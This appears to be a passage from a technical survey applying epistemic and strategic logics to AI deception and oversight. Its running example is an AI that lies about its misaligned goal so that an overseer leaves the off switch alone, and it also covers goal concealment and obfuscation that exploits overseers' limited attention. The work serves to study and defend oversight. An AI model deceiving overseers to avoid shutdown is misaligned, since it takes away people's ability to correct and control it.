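Under the first definition, a lies to b when a tells b that φ, believes that φ is false and intends b to believe φ. A second definition replaces the last condition with I_a B_b B_a φ, meaning that a only intends b to believe that a believes φ. This covers a crime boss who knows that a gang member is an undercover agent and tells the agent that there are no informants in the gang. The boss cannot hope that the agent will believe this, but can hope that the agent will think the boss believes it.

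They also define lying with an objective, where the speaker uses one false statement to produce a different belief. For example, if the AI falsely says that the log is clean so that b will conclude ¬m, it is lying with the objective ¬m. The AI need not care what b believes about the log, except as a means to that conclusion.

These definitions describe the speaker's attitudes but do not specify what the listener believes afterwards. To express successful deception, Sakama and colleagues add a causal connective, as in LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ, but do not work out its logic. Action models compute the listener's new beliefs but do not represent intention. Since a precondition can be any formula, the two approaches could be combined by giving the lie event the precondition B_a ¬φ ∧ I_a B_b φ. This would also require a rule for how intentions change after an event, which neither approach provides.

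The dynamic operators can already express part of what the intention adds. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda distinguish *conditioned* deception, a learned or instinctive response, from *tactical* deception, which an agent uses because of its effect on someone else's beliefs. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

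A tactical liar at least expects to be believed, which we can write as B_a[¡_a φ]B_b φ. When the AI lies about its goal, the rules for lies simplify this to

B_a B_b(B_a ¬m → ¬m).

That is, the AI believes that b is sure the AI would be right about its goal if it believed ¬m. This suggests a test like the one for the dog. If the AI learns that b doubts its self-knowledge, it has less reason to say "not m" if it is lying tactically, but it will say it anyway if the response is conditioned. The formula still doesn't capture intention, because an agent can foresee an effect without wanting it.

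### Deception defined by behaviour or effect

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) infer belief and intention from behaviour, using definitions from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ and would have acted differently if it had observed ¬φ. It intends to cause an outcome if it would have been willing to follow a different policy if that outcome had been guaranteed. Agent S deceives agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

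In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack. It also gains 1 if it is strong and defends, or weak and retreats.

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The target acts as though it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. Under the definition, the target therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and a weak signaller deceives it.

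The logic of arrows gives a different verdict. Both types defend, so the target considers both possible and has no false belief.

The same disagreement arises in the running example if the overseer b presses the switch only on believing m and the AI stays silent. b is unsure about m but acts as it would after observing ¬m, and would have pressed after observing m. By the causal definition, b therefore believes ¬m, and the silent AI deceives b, provided that it would have been willing to confess if b were certain not to press. A cautious overseer with the same arrows presses, and so counts as believing m. The causal definition therefore depends on the switch rule, which is not part of the epistemic model, but it does track whether b acts, which is what matters for control.

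Chen and colleagues don't require intention at all. In their functional definition, a signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit.
- The action is rational given what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's, whether or not it is false.

The AI's lie about its goal meets all three conditions, because the AI keeps running, an overseer who believes ¬m has reason to leave the switch alone, and the AI believes m. The updated epistemic model, the switch rule and a list of benefits are enough to check this. If the AI were honestly mistaken about its goal, the third condition would fail, because both agents would believe ¬m.

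Chen and colleagues also look for a pattern that separates deception from errors that happen to benefit the sender. The signal should become more likely the more the sender benefits from it, recur in similar situations, and causally affect what the receiver does. A single update cannot show this pattern, but one could compare models in which the AI has more or less to gain.

Leaving out intention matters little for working out what b believes after a given event and whether b then presses the switch. Intention is more important for predicting when the AI will deceive again, because two systems can produce the same false belief for different reasons, and those reasons can call for different remedies.

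### Whether a language model believes anything

Even the functional definition refers to the sender's beliefs, as do the preconditions of lies, bluffs and truthful statements. If a language model has no beliefs, it believes neither φ nor ¬φ for any φ, so the logic classifies all its statements as bluffs.

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that researchers often infer too much from outputs that look deceptive. For example, a program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade without admitting it a quarter of the time, but nothing in the program would select that combination for its effect on anyone.

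A related problem arises when a model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then answers "7" when a user later asks for the number. Repeating this exchange with the same inputs and no randomness until the final answer puts the model in the same state each time, yet random sampling can make it name different numbers. So it had not chosen any particular number beforehand.

In the terms used here, a question is an event. When an auditor asks the AI about its earlier goal, the question changes the AI before it answers. This gives a reason to doubt the running example's assumption that the AI knows whether m is true before anyone asks.

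Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise a similar difficulty about prompts. Researchers often conclude that an AI has lied because it contradicts what it said in another context, but the new prompt may have changed what the AI believes. If so, the second statement is truthful. An epistemic model of the episode would need an extra event before the second statement that changes the AI's arrows.

There is also evidence on the other side. Shkolnikov ran guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight models. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can causally affect whether a model prefers a deceptive answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's outputs fit an underlying belief state that predicts its other outputs, and concludes that attributing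 beliefs can be a useful abstraction. The tests covered only single decisions, and the paper grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

A predictive notion of belief would be enough for the logic, provided the predictions are fairly stable. If a model's answers about m change with the wording of the question, no single set of arrows describes its beliefs about m.

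The overseer's half of the model depends less on this dispute. A modeller could replace the lie, bluff and truthful statement with two events, "the AI says φ and φ is true" and "the AI says φ and φ is false", and give the overseer b an arrow from each event to the first. The overseer still ends up with a false belief about m and still leaves the switch alone. But the modeller can no longer distinguish a lie from a bluff or a mistake, and so can't use that distinction to help judge whether the AI needs better information or different incentives.

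### Degrees of belief

Arrows show only whether an overseer considers a possibility open, so an overseer who is 51% sure of ¬m has the same arrows as one who is 99% sure. The cautious overseer presses the switch in both cases. This rule would shut down almost every real system, since overseers can rarely rule out m altogether.

A probabilistic version gives each world a probability, and gives each event a probability of happening in each world. Suppose that before the AI speaks, b thinks m is 10% likely. Suppose also that an AI with the assigned goal always says "not m", and that one with the wrong goal says it with probability q and otherwise confesses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of m after b hears "not m" is

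0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

If q is 0, a misaligned AI would always confess, so the statement rules out m, as it does for the credulous listener. If q is 1, both kinds of AI say the same thing and the probability stays at 10%. Plain arrows cannot distinguish values of q above 0, because m remains possible for all of them.

The switch rule can now use a threshold. Suppose b presses when m is at least 5% likely. Then b would press before the AI speaks, and would not press after hearing "not m" only if q is below about 47%.

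Probabilities also change what happens when the speakers disagree. If q is 40%, m is about 4% likely after the AI's statement. When an inspector who is right 95% of the time then says "m", the probability of m rises to about 46%, and b presses. The order of the two statements makes no difference if neither speaker's words depend on the other's, whereas it does matter for the skeptic, who keeps the first statement, and the reviser, who keeps the last.

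If b gives m a probability of zero, no report can raise it. If b hears something that had a probability of zero, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, which is the probabilistic version of the earlier problem of a credulous listener losing every arrow.

Finding the numbers is the harder problem. Here q depends on how often an AI with the wrong goal would admit to having it. We cannot learn that rate from a few trials of a party game, and any measured rate could be misleading if the model recognises tests.

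### Drawing every consequence

In all these models, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, an agent who communicates φ also communicates everything that φ entails. They acknowledge both features but do not try to solve the problem.

Assuming a logically perfect overseer excludes a kind of deception that matters in practice. Chen and colleagues describe *obfuscation*, in which an AI hides misinformation in complex, authoritative-looking text. A logically perfect overseer would immediately notice any contradiction in that text, and would find every flaw that can be deduced from the code of a long program. The model therefore cannot represent how an AI might exploit an overseer's limited time or attention.

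We can't assume the idealisation is safe, because something that deceives a perfect reasoner will not always deceive a person. When the AI truthfully said that the log was clean, it misled b because b drew a conclusion from that statement. An overseer who never connected the log to the AI's goal would still have been unsure about m, and a cautious one would have asked further questions.

The formalism allows a partial remedy. Suppose the overseer, b, has read the code of a program that contains a back door but has not realised that the back door is there. The modeller can treat "the code contains a back door" as a separate basic fact and include a world with the same code but no back door. That world is impossible, but b doesn't know that. With it included, b can be certain of the code but unsure about the back door. The modeller still has to decide by hand which conclusions b has failed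 to draw.

In these models, the AI also reasons perfectly, so it sees all the consequences of its lies. A check based on this assumption will tend to overestimate the AI, which is better than underestimating it.

### Events nobody listed

An action model contains only the events the modeller thought of. If an AI deceives its overseers in some other way, a proof that they can still stop it does not apply.

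Current research is not a reliable source for a complete list of events. *From Hallucination to Scheming* derives its categories from existing studies and does not claim to be complete. All 50 benchmarks it surveys test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on technically true but misleading statements. A list based on what researchers have tested would therefore contain many kinds of lie and few of the deceptions that involve no false statement. Such a gap can matter. In the loan experiment, the monitor's designers had anticipated explicit mentions of nationality, but training produced summaries that conveyed it another way.

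Like the deceived agent b, a modeller who has left out an event can be certain of something false.

A modeller could avoid listing the ways in which b might acquire a false belief by starting from the outcome. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi's theorem guarantees that every consistent outcome can result from some event, so the modeller could begin with the false beliefs that would stop b from pressing, such as B_b ¬m when m is true, and ask what b could still do if b came to hold one of them. The modeller would still have to list the facts that b might be wrong about.

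Another option is to add a catch-all event, *something else*, which can happen in any world. But b would then consider m possible whatever the AI said, so a cautious b would always press and the AI could never run.

Ranking *something else* as less plausible than a truthful statement avoids this. A switch rule based on belief then lets the AI run after it says "not m", and b can return to *something else* if later evidence contradicts the truthful explanation. Until then, a deceived overseer behaves exactly like one who never considered that possibility.

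## What ability operators say about a deceived overseer

Epistemic models describe what the overseer b believes, and a switch rule determines whether b presses the switch, but neither describes what b *could* do. Logics of strategic ability describe what an agent or group can bring about regardless of what everyone else does. They can express "the overseer can shut the system down" as a formula, so one can check whether a lie makes that formula false.

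### Games and strategies

Coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed around 2000, has an operator for what a group of agents, or coalition, can ensure in a single step. Suppose b can ensure that the system turns off if an alarm sounds, and the inspector c can ensure that the alarm sounds. By one of the logic's principles, b and c together can then ensure that the system turns off.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), by Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, also covers outcomes further in the future. Its models are *concurrent game structures*, which Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, define by these parts:

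- a finite set of agents, and a set of states with a list of the facts true in each;
- a non-empty set of available moves for each agent in each state;
- a transition function, which gives the next state once every agent has chosen a move.

A strategy for one agent picks an available move in every state, and a strategy S_A for coalition A consists of one strategy for each member. The other agents can still do anything, so S_A usually allows many futures. Each future is an infinite sequence of states, or *path*, and out(q, S_A) is the set of paths that can occur if A follows S_A from state q. The ability operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ has these truth conditions at q:

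- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true if, for some S_A, φ is true at the next state of every path in out(q, S_A).
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true if, for some S_A, φ is true at every state of every such path.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true if, for some S_A, every such path reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true at all states before it.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that A can ensure that φ is true now or later. It is the special case of the last operator in which nothing has to hold before φ does.

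In the running example, let *off* mean that the system is off. The game has four states, because the system is either running or off and m is either true or false. While the system is running, b can press or wait. Pressing turns the system off without changing m, and waiting changes nothing. The AI and the inspector each have a single move, which does not affect the switch. Once off, the system stays off.

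"The overseer can eventually switch the system off" then becomes ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off. This formula is true in both running states because, if b's strategy is always to press, every path reaches an off state after one step.

### Why a lie leaves the formula true

Suppose the AI says "not m" before b moves. The lie deletes some of b's arrows, but the truth conditions above don't depend on arrows, so deleting them cannot change the truth value of ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off or of any other ATL formula without belief operators.

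Product update takes slightly more work, because it replaces the states. The following construction and proof are new. Take a game and an action model whose events have no postconditions, and build a new game as follows:

1. Its states are pairs (q, e), where q is a state of the old game and e records which event took place. A pair can be the situation right after the event only if the precondition of e was true at q.
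2. The facts and available moves at (q, e) are those at q.
3. If some combination of moves leads from q to q′ in the old game, it leads from (q, e) to (q′, e) in the new one.
4. The arrows right after the event are those of product update.

An ATL formula without belief operators is true at (q, e) exactly when it is true at q. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. Basic facts have the same truth value at both states by step 2, and the cases for negation and conjunction follow directly.

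For a formula that begins with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the proof uses the fact that e stays the same throughout the game. Removing e from every state therefore matches the paths from (q, e) one to one with the paths from q. A strategy in the old game gives a strategy in the new one, and vice versa, if A makes the same move at (q′, e) as at q′. Matching strategies allow matching paths. By the induction hypothesis, the shorter formulas inside ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ have the same truth values along these paths, so A can enforce the outcome in one game exactly when it can in the other.

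The result is a simple case of a more general one. *Alternating bisimulations* are a way of matching two games state by state. Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020) note in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* that the paper that introduced these bisimulations already related them to the formulas of a richer version of ATL under perfect information.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

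- **The event changes no facts.** If the AI secretly cut the wire to the switch, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off could become false. Deleting the warning from the log would not make it false, because the switch works whatever the log contains.
- **Moves do not depend on belief.** A modeller could write the cautious switch rule into the game, so that b can press only while considering m possible. The lie would then make ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off false, but the game would wrongly imply that b is physically unable to press.
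- **The formula is only about physical outcomes.** The lie can change whether b is able to find out that m is true.
- **Strategies may depend on the actual state**, whether or not the agent knows which state that is.

Under these assumptions, no number of lies affects b's control as ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off defines it. The formula correctly implies that the switch works. But under this definition, a deceived overseer who will never press the switch has as much control as one who knows the truth.

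A more demanding goal does not help. Suppose b should switch the system off if and only if m is true, written off ↔ m. The formula ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X(off ↔ m) is true in both running states because b has the strategy "press if m is true, otherwise wait". This strategy exists as a function from states to moves, but b cannot follow it without knowing whether m is true.

### Strategies that an agent can carry out

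Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this problem with a banker and a robber. The banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and leaves. The robber then types a number. The right one opens the safe, and the wrong one locks him in the vault. In ATL, the robber can ensure that the safe opens, because he can type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1. Adding a knowledge operator does not solve the problem, because it is then also true that he *knows* he can open the safe.

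The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same move in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. The robber cannot tell the two codes apart, so he has to type the same number for both. Before the banker sets the code, the robber therefore has no uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe.

But uniformity alone isn't enough. Suppose the banker has already set the code to 0. "Type 0 whatever the code is" is then a uniform strategy that works. So the robber has no successful strategy at the start but gains one once the banker sets the code, although he has learned nothing about it. He even knows that he has one, because one of the two numbers must be right, but he doesn't know which number it is.

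Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore distinguish four levels of ability, from strongest to weakest:

1. The agent has a uniform strategy that works and knows which one it is.
2. The agent knows only that some uniform strategy works.
3. Some uniform strategy works, whether or not the agent knows this.
4. The agent could happen to behave in a way that works, though perhaps no uniform strategy describes that behaviour.

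Philosophers call knowledge at the top level *de re* (of a particular thing) and knowledge at the next level *de dicto* (of a statement). According to *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016), agents at the top level can "identify and execute" a strategy, and agents at the bottom level might succeed "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

ATL_ir, a version of ATL, expresses the top level. Its ability operator requires a single uniform strategy that succeeds from every state that some member of the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one. When b is unsure whether m is true, b lacks this kind of ability for the goal off ↔ m, because pressing fails in the not-m world and waiting fails in the m-world. But b has the other three kinds, since pressing works in the actual world and b knows that one of the two moves is right.

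Other logics express the difference through the order of the operators. In a game from *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli 2014), A secretly chooses 0 or 1, then B chooses 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. After A's choice, "B knows that there is a strategy by which B wins" is true. "There is a strategy by which B knows that B wins" should be false, because B has not seen A's number. But Belardinelli's definitions let a strategy depend on the whole state, including the secret number, so the strategy "choose the number that A did not choose" makes the second sentence true. The order of the operators gives the intended result only if strategies must also be uniform.

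*An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) instead includes each agent's current strategy in the state. Formulas can then express what an agent knows when it takes its own strategy into account, or that it knows another agent's strategy. For example, a formula could express that b knows the AI's strategy is to say "not m" whatever its goal.

### When the right move looks wrong

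The logics just described all represent knowledge, so an agent always considers the actual state possible. Belardinelli and colleagues define a strategy's *objective* outcomes as the paths that can start from the actual state, and its *subjective* outcomes as the paths that can start from any state the agents cannot distinguish from it. The subjective outcomes therefore include all the objective ones, so a strategy that succeeds in every subjective outcome also succeeds in fact.

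This link can fail when b's belief is false. After the lie, b's only arrow from the m-world leads to the not-m world, so b considers only the not-m world possible. If b waits, the system keeps running in both worlds. That makes off ↔ m true in the not-m world, but m is true in the actual world, so waiting fails there. Pressing would succeed, but b believes that it would fail.

To express this, we need formulas that name moves. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a logic with such formulas, in which ⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X φ means that if b makes move α, φ will be true at the next state whatever the others do. For one-step goals, this gives three notions of ability, which are assembled here for the running example:

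- **Actual ability:** for some move α, ⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X φ is true.
- **Believed ability:** for some move α, B_b⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X φ is true.
- **Sound ability:** for some move α, both ⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X φ and B_b⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X φ are true.

The following table applies them at the m-world to the goal off ↔ m, with the move that qualifies in each case.

| | b is unsure about m | After the AI's lie "not m" | After an honest "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
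| Actual ability | Yes: press | Yes: press | Yes: press |
| Believed ability | No | Yes: wait | Yes: press |
| Sound ability | No | No | Yes: press |

Actual ability is the same in all three cases, as the invariance proof implies. Applying the ATL_ir condition to b's belief arrows measures believed ability instead, and by that measure the lie gives b an ability that b lacked before. A safety check that used ATL_ir with belief arrows would therefore count the deception as an improvement in control.

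Sound ability avoids this error by requiring the same move to succeed both in the actual world and in every world b considers possible. Requiring actual and believed ability separately would not prevent the error, because after the lie b has both, but through different moves.

In the table, b is unsure before the lie and has no sound ability to lose, so the lie only prevents b from gaining it. An overseer who revises its beliefs can lose it. Suppose the inspector has convinced b of m. Pressing then succeeds in the actual world, which is also the one b considers most plausible. When the AI says "not m", b comes to believe that waiting is right and loses sound ability. Because b has both actual and believed ability before and after the lie, checking only those two would miss the loss.

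Sound ability can also be lost, because it may rest on a true belief that a later true statement would overturn. A stricter condition would require safe belief instead of ordinary belief.

The result also depends on the goal. If the goal is *off* or "off if m", pressing succeeds in every world, so b has sound ability before and after the lie. Deception affects sound ability only if the goal also counts a needless shutdown as a failure. Sound ability concerns only what b can do, so stronger control formulas are needed to express what b will do.

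A false belief may also do no harm if b can correct it in time. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a junction where turning left would take it across the path of an oncoming car. It should turn if the other car is fast and drive straight on if the other car is slow. It assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but at a distance its sensor swaps the two colours, so at first it believes it should turn when it should not. But it has to move forward one step before it reaches the junction, and from there it sees the colour correctly and can change its plan.

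Rakow calls a system *autonomous-decisive* if it can choose its actions from its beliefs and still achieve its goals in the intended setting. Such a system can make temporary errors. With the one-step goal off ↔ m, however, b has to be right at the next move. If the AI needed several steps to do damage, b would have more time to discover the lie.

### The overseer and the inspector together

The inspector c knows that m is true, so one might expect b and c together to find the right move. Jamroga and Ågotnes compare ways a group can identify a strategy. In one of their examples, a company can't tell which of three phases the market is in. One expert can recognise only an oligopoly, and another only a bad economy. In the remaining phase, which favours small firms, neither expert alone can identify a successful strategy, but they can by pooling what they know.

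Formally, a group pools its knowledge by keeping only the worlds that every member considers possible. Before the lie, b considers both worlds possible and c considers only the m-world possible. Together they keep only the m-world, so they can identify pressing as the right move.

After the lie, pooling fails. From the m-world, b's only arrow leads to the not-m world and c's only arrow leads back to the m-world, so no world remains that both consider possible. Every move then counts as successful for every goal, just as a credulous listener with no arrows believes everything, and the coalition counts as able to do anything. ATL_ir instead requires success in every world that at least one member considers possible. That again includes both worlds, and no single move achieves off ↔ m in both, so the coalition counts as unable to reach that goal.

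Another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's operators gives a more useful result. It expresses that one agent can identify a strategy for another, as when a consulting firm plans a client's production. The strategy must succeed in every world the adviser considers possible, while the client only has to be able to carry it out. By this standard, the inspector can identify "press" as the right move for b both before and after the lie. Whether b takes the advice depends on how b responds to statements that contradict b's beliefs.

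### Strategies that rest on trusted data

Jiang and Naumov (2023), in *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, give a full logic of strategies that agents believe will work. Their main example is the American Patriot missile system, which failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile over Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. Because of a tiny rounding error, the launcher's clock was off by about 0.34 seconds after more than 100 hours of operation. A Scud travels over 500 metres in that time, so the Patriot aimed in the wrong direction, and the Scud killed 28 soldiers.

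The radar had measured the Scud's position and velocity correctly, and the Patriot was capable of hitting it. The system had both actual ability and believed ability, but the launch direction that gave it one was different from the direction that gave it the other. Nobody had lied to the system, so a check for sound ability detects honest errors as well as deception.

In Jiang and Naumov's logic, beliefs come from data. The formula [C]_X^T φ means that the values of the data in X are enough to identify a joint move for coalition C that achieves φ, assuming the data in T are trustworthy. The move must lead to φ from every state where T is trustworthy and X has the same values as in the actual state, ignoring outcomes in which T is no longer trustworthy. If T is empty, these states always include the actual one, so the move works. Otherwise they may not include it, and the move may fail.

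We can treat the AI's statement "not m" as an item of data that is trustworthy in the not-m world and untrustworthy in the m-world. If b trusts it, a strategy for off ↔ m needs to work only in the not-m world, and waiting does. If b does not trust it, the strategy must work in both worlds, and b has no such strategy.

If b trusts both the AI's "not m" and the inspector's "m", no state remains in which both are trustworthy. Under the definition, b then has a strategy for every goal, including impossible ones. This is the same inconsistency as the credulous overseer's, expressed in terms of ability.

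Jiang and Naumov keep a version of Pauly's cooperation principle that applies only when both coalitions rely on the same data and trust the same data. An overseer who trusts the AI and an inspector who does not would fail this condition, so we could not use the principle to combine their abilities.

They also distinguish trust before a move from trust after it. Suppose 25 people are about to vote on a regulation, and a newspaper reports that 10 support it, 10 oppose it and 5 are undecided. Three of the undecided voters can get it passed by voting yes if the newspaper is right and the official who counts the votes afterwards makes no mistake. An overseer may likewise need to trust one source about whether to press and another, such as a status display, about whether pressing worked, and an AI could deceive b through either source.

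### Two studies with a fixed game

Checking these formulas by computer, or *model checking*, becomes harder as the notion of ability becomes more realistic. For ATL with perfect information, the time needed is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. For ATL_ir the problem is Δ₂^P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm solves the problem in general when agents with imperfect information can remember the whole history. Modellers therefore often give agents no memory beyond what the current state contains.

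*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) applies ATL to a network of AI agents that learn from each other. Each honest agent gathers data, trains a local model and passes it to the next agent in a ring. The receiver accepts or rejects the model based on its quality. If it accepts, it merges the model with its own, and the merged model has the higher of the two qualities.

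They add an intruder in one of two forms. An *impersonator* gathers no data and trains no model, but can fake the quality of the model it shares, so that the next agent accepts it. A *man in the middle* intercepts models and passes them on to other agents. For each form they check whether the intruder has a strategy to ensure, whenever sharing has taken place, that:

- every honest agent's model has quality at most k;
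- at least one honest agent's model has quality at most k.

| Intruder | Agents in the system | Largest model checked | Can hold back every honest agent? | Can hold back at least one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 2 to 5 | 94 million states, 624 million transitions | No | Yes |
| Man in the middle | 3 to 5 | 72 million states, 503 million transitions | No | Yes |

Exact checking would have been infeasible, so Kurpiewski and colleagues used an approximation. It gave a definite answer in every case that finished, but each formula took about seven hours to check on the largest impersonator model, and systems with six agents exceeded the eight-hour limit. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

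They conclude that the attacks can stop some agents from getting good models, and that the design guarantees at least one good model. The formula about a single agent supports the first conclusion, although they attribute it to the other formula. The guarantee doesn't follow from either formula, because every model could still turn out poor even though the intruder cannot force that outcome.

The impersonator's false claim about quality resembles a lie, but the study doesn't represent beliefs. The modeller writes the claim's effect directly into the game, as a transition in which the receiver accepts the model. The modeller can then check what an intruder can achieve through deceptions already worked out by hand. In logics whose moves are updates, the modeller can instead compute a claim's effect on the listener's beliefs.

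*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) does include what agents know, and extends ATL with a measure of uncertainty. Its example is a voter who wants to hide her votes on two proposals from someone trying to coerce her. Suppose the coercer has learned that she voted the same way on both. He knows neither vote, but he has narrowed the four possible combinations to two. A formula that requires only that he know neither vote would not capture this.

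Their measure, the *Hartley measure*, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations the agent considers possible. Four combinations give 2 bits of uncertainty and two give 1 bit. The security requirement is that the voter can cast her vote while keeping the coercer's uncertainty at 2 bits or more. Ordinary knowledge operators can express the same properties, but Tabatabaei and Jamroga prove that some of the formulas become exponentially longer.

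The measure suits an AI that conceals its goal. An overseer who is unsure about m has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the AI keeps its secret while that uncertainty stays above 0. With four candidate goals, the overseer would start with 2 bits, and the measure would also show a partial leak.

Tabatabaei and Jamroga's agents always consider the actual state possible, so an agent with zero uncertainty knows the truth. But if we apply the same count to belief arrows, which can exclude the actual state, b's uncertainty about m falls from 1 bit to 0 after the AI's lie, just as it does after an honest confession. An AI required to remove all of b's uncertainty about its goal could therefore meet the requirement by lying.

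## Combining belief-changing actions with coalition operators

In the games of the last section, the modeller had to work out the effects of a lie by hand. Several logics include these effects in the formalism. In some, the players' moves are announcements or events that update an epistemic model. In others, a formula can contain an edit to the game, followed by a claim about what a coalition can do in the edited game. Most of these logics assume truthful speakers or S5 models, so they cannot represent a deceived overseer as they stand, but some of their results do not need that assumption.

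### Announcing what a group knows

*Group announcement logic* has an operator for what a group can achieve by telling the truth. Each member announces something she knows, everybody hears the announcements together, and the update deletes the worlds where any announcement is false. *Coalition announcement logic* adds the requirement from coalition logic that the group succeed whatever the other agents truthfully announce at the same time.

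Galimullin and Alechina (2018), in *Coalition and Group Announcement Logic (Corrected Version)*, combine the two. Their models are S5, and an announcement by a group G is a conjunction ψ_G of formulas B_i φ_i, one for each member i. With N as the set of all agents, the operators have these truth conditions at a world:

- ⟨G⟩φ is true if G can make some true announcement ψ_G after which φ is true.
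- ⟨[G]⟩φ is true if G can make some true announcement ψ_G such that φ is true after ψ_G ∧ χ, for every true announcement χ by the agents in N∖G.

The formulas φ_i can contain belief operators but not ⟨G⟩ or ⟨[G]⟩, because the definition would then be circular.

In their example, Cath wakes up on a train and does not know whether it has passed Manchester. Ann and Bob know that it has not. If Ann wants to keep this from Cath and Bob wants to tell her, Ann cannot stop him. If Ann and Bob cooperate, they can keep Cath ignorant by announcing something trivial, such as "either it is raining in Liverpool or it isn't".

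The running example has the same structure, with the overseer b in Cath's place. At the m-world:

- ⟨[{c}]⟩B_b m is true. The inspector announces m, and no true statement by the AI or the overseer can stop b from believing it.
- ⟨[{a}]⟩¬B_b m is false, because the inspector can announce m whatever the AI says.
- ⟨[{a, c}]⟩¬B_b m is true. The AI and the inspector can both announce something trivial, and b knows nothing that would settle the question.

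So if everyone is truthful, the AI can keep its goal secret only with the inspector's help. An AI that could say "not m" while the inspector says "m" might do better, but the operators do not range over statements that the speaker believes to be false.

One might expect it to matter whether the other agents speak at the same time as G or afterwards, when they have heard what G said. Galimullin and Alechina prove that waiting gives them no advantage:

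⟨[G]⟩φ → ⟨G⟩[N∖G]φ.

Here [N∖G]φ means that φ holds after every announcement by the agents outside G. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can say beforehand, in conditional form, anything she could say after hearing G. For example, if Cath would learn from Bob that the train has not passed Manchester, she can first announce, "If you say that it hasn't, I will know it." The question of whether the converse also holds was left open.

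### An axiom system and its repair

The axiom system for the combined logic extends Plaza's rules for announcements. It uses a *relativised* operator [G, χ]φ, which means that χ is true and that φ holds after χ together with any announcement by G. Its two new axioms, the second in an equivalent form, are:

- [G, χ]φ → χ ∧ [!(ψ_G ∧ χ)]φ, for every announcement ψ_G.
- [N∖G, ψ_G]φ → ⟨[G]⟩φ, for every announcement ψ_G.

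The first is that whatever holds after every announcement holds after any particular one. The second is that G can secure φ if some announcement by G leads to φ whatever the others announce alongside it.

The system also has rules with infinitely many premises. To derive that φ holds after every announcement by G, one must first derive it separately for each formula that G might announce. In 2018 it was an open problem whether a finite system exists for group or coalition announcement logic. Galimullin and Alechina also knew of no complete system, finite or not, for coalition announcement logic by itself.

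The relativised operator was introduced because the completeness proof in the original version of *Coalition and Group Announcement Logic* (Galimullin and Alechina, 2017) had a gap. At one step, the proof builds a large consistent set of formulas. If the set contains ⟨[G]⟩φ, the proof has to add a particular announcement by G, along with the information that this announcement works against every reply. The 2017 proof added the announcement but did not show that the set could also contain everything required about the replies. With the relativised operator, the single formula [N∖G, ψ_G]φ covers all the replies. The correction left completeness for the original pair of operators open and dropped two propositions about merging successive coalition announcements.

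### Games whose moves are events

An announcement reaches everybody and changes no facts, so modelling private messages, tampering and the off switch requires a wider choice of moves. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) describes *DEL games*, in which the moves are events from an action model. A game starts from a finite epistemic model and a finite list of events, each belonging to one player. The player whose turn it is chooses an event whose precondition is true, and product update gives the next position.

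In the running example, the AI might choose between a true and a false report about its goal, depending on which world is actual, and b then chooses between *press* and *wait*. *Press* has the postcondition that the system is off.

Maubert and colleagues study two kinds of player. A *controller* stands outside the model and sees everything, including which world is actual. It plays against an environment that also sees everything, while the agents only observe and update their beliefs. In the *distributed* version the agents themselves play, in two teams, and each member of the first team needs a uniform strategy. Three further conditions then apply:

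1. Everybody knows who starts.
2. Everybody always knows whose turn it is.
3. A player always knows which events she can choose.

In both versions the first side wins if it reaches a situation where a given epistemic formula is true, whatever its opponents do.

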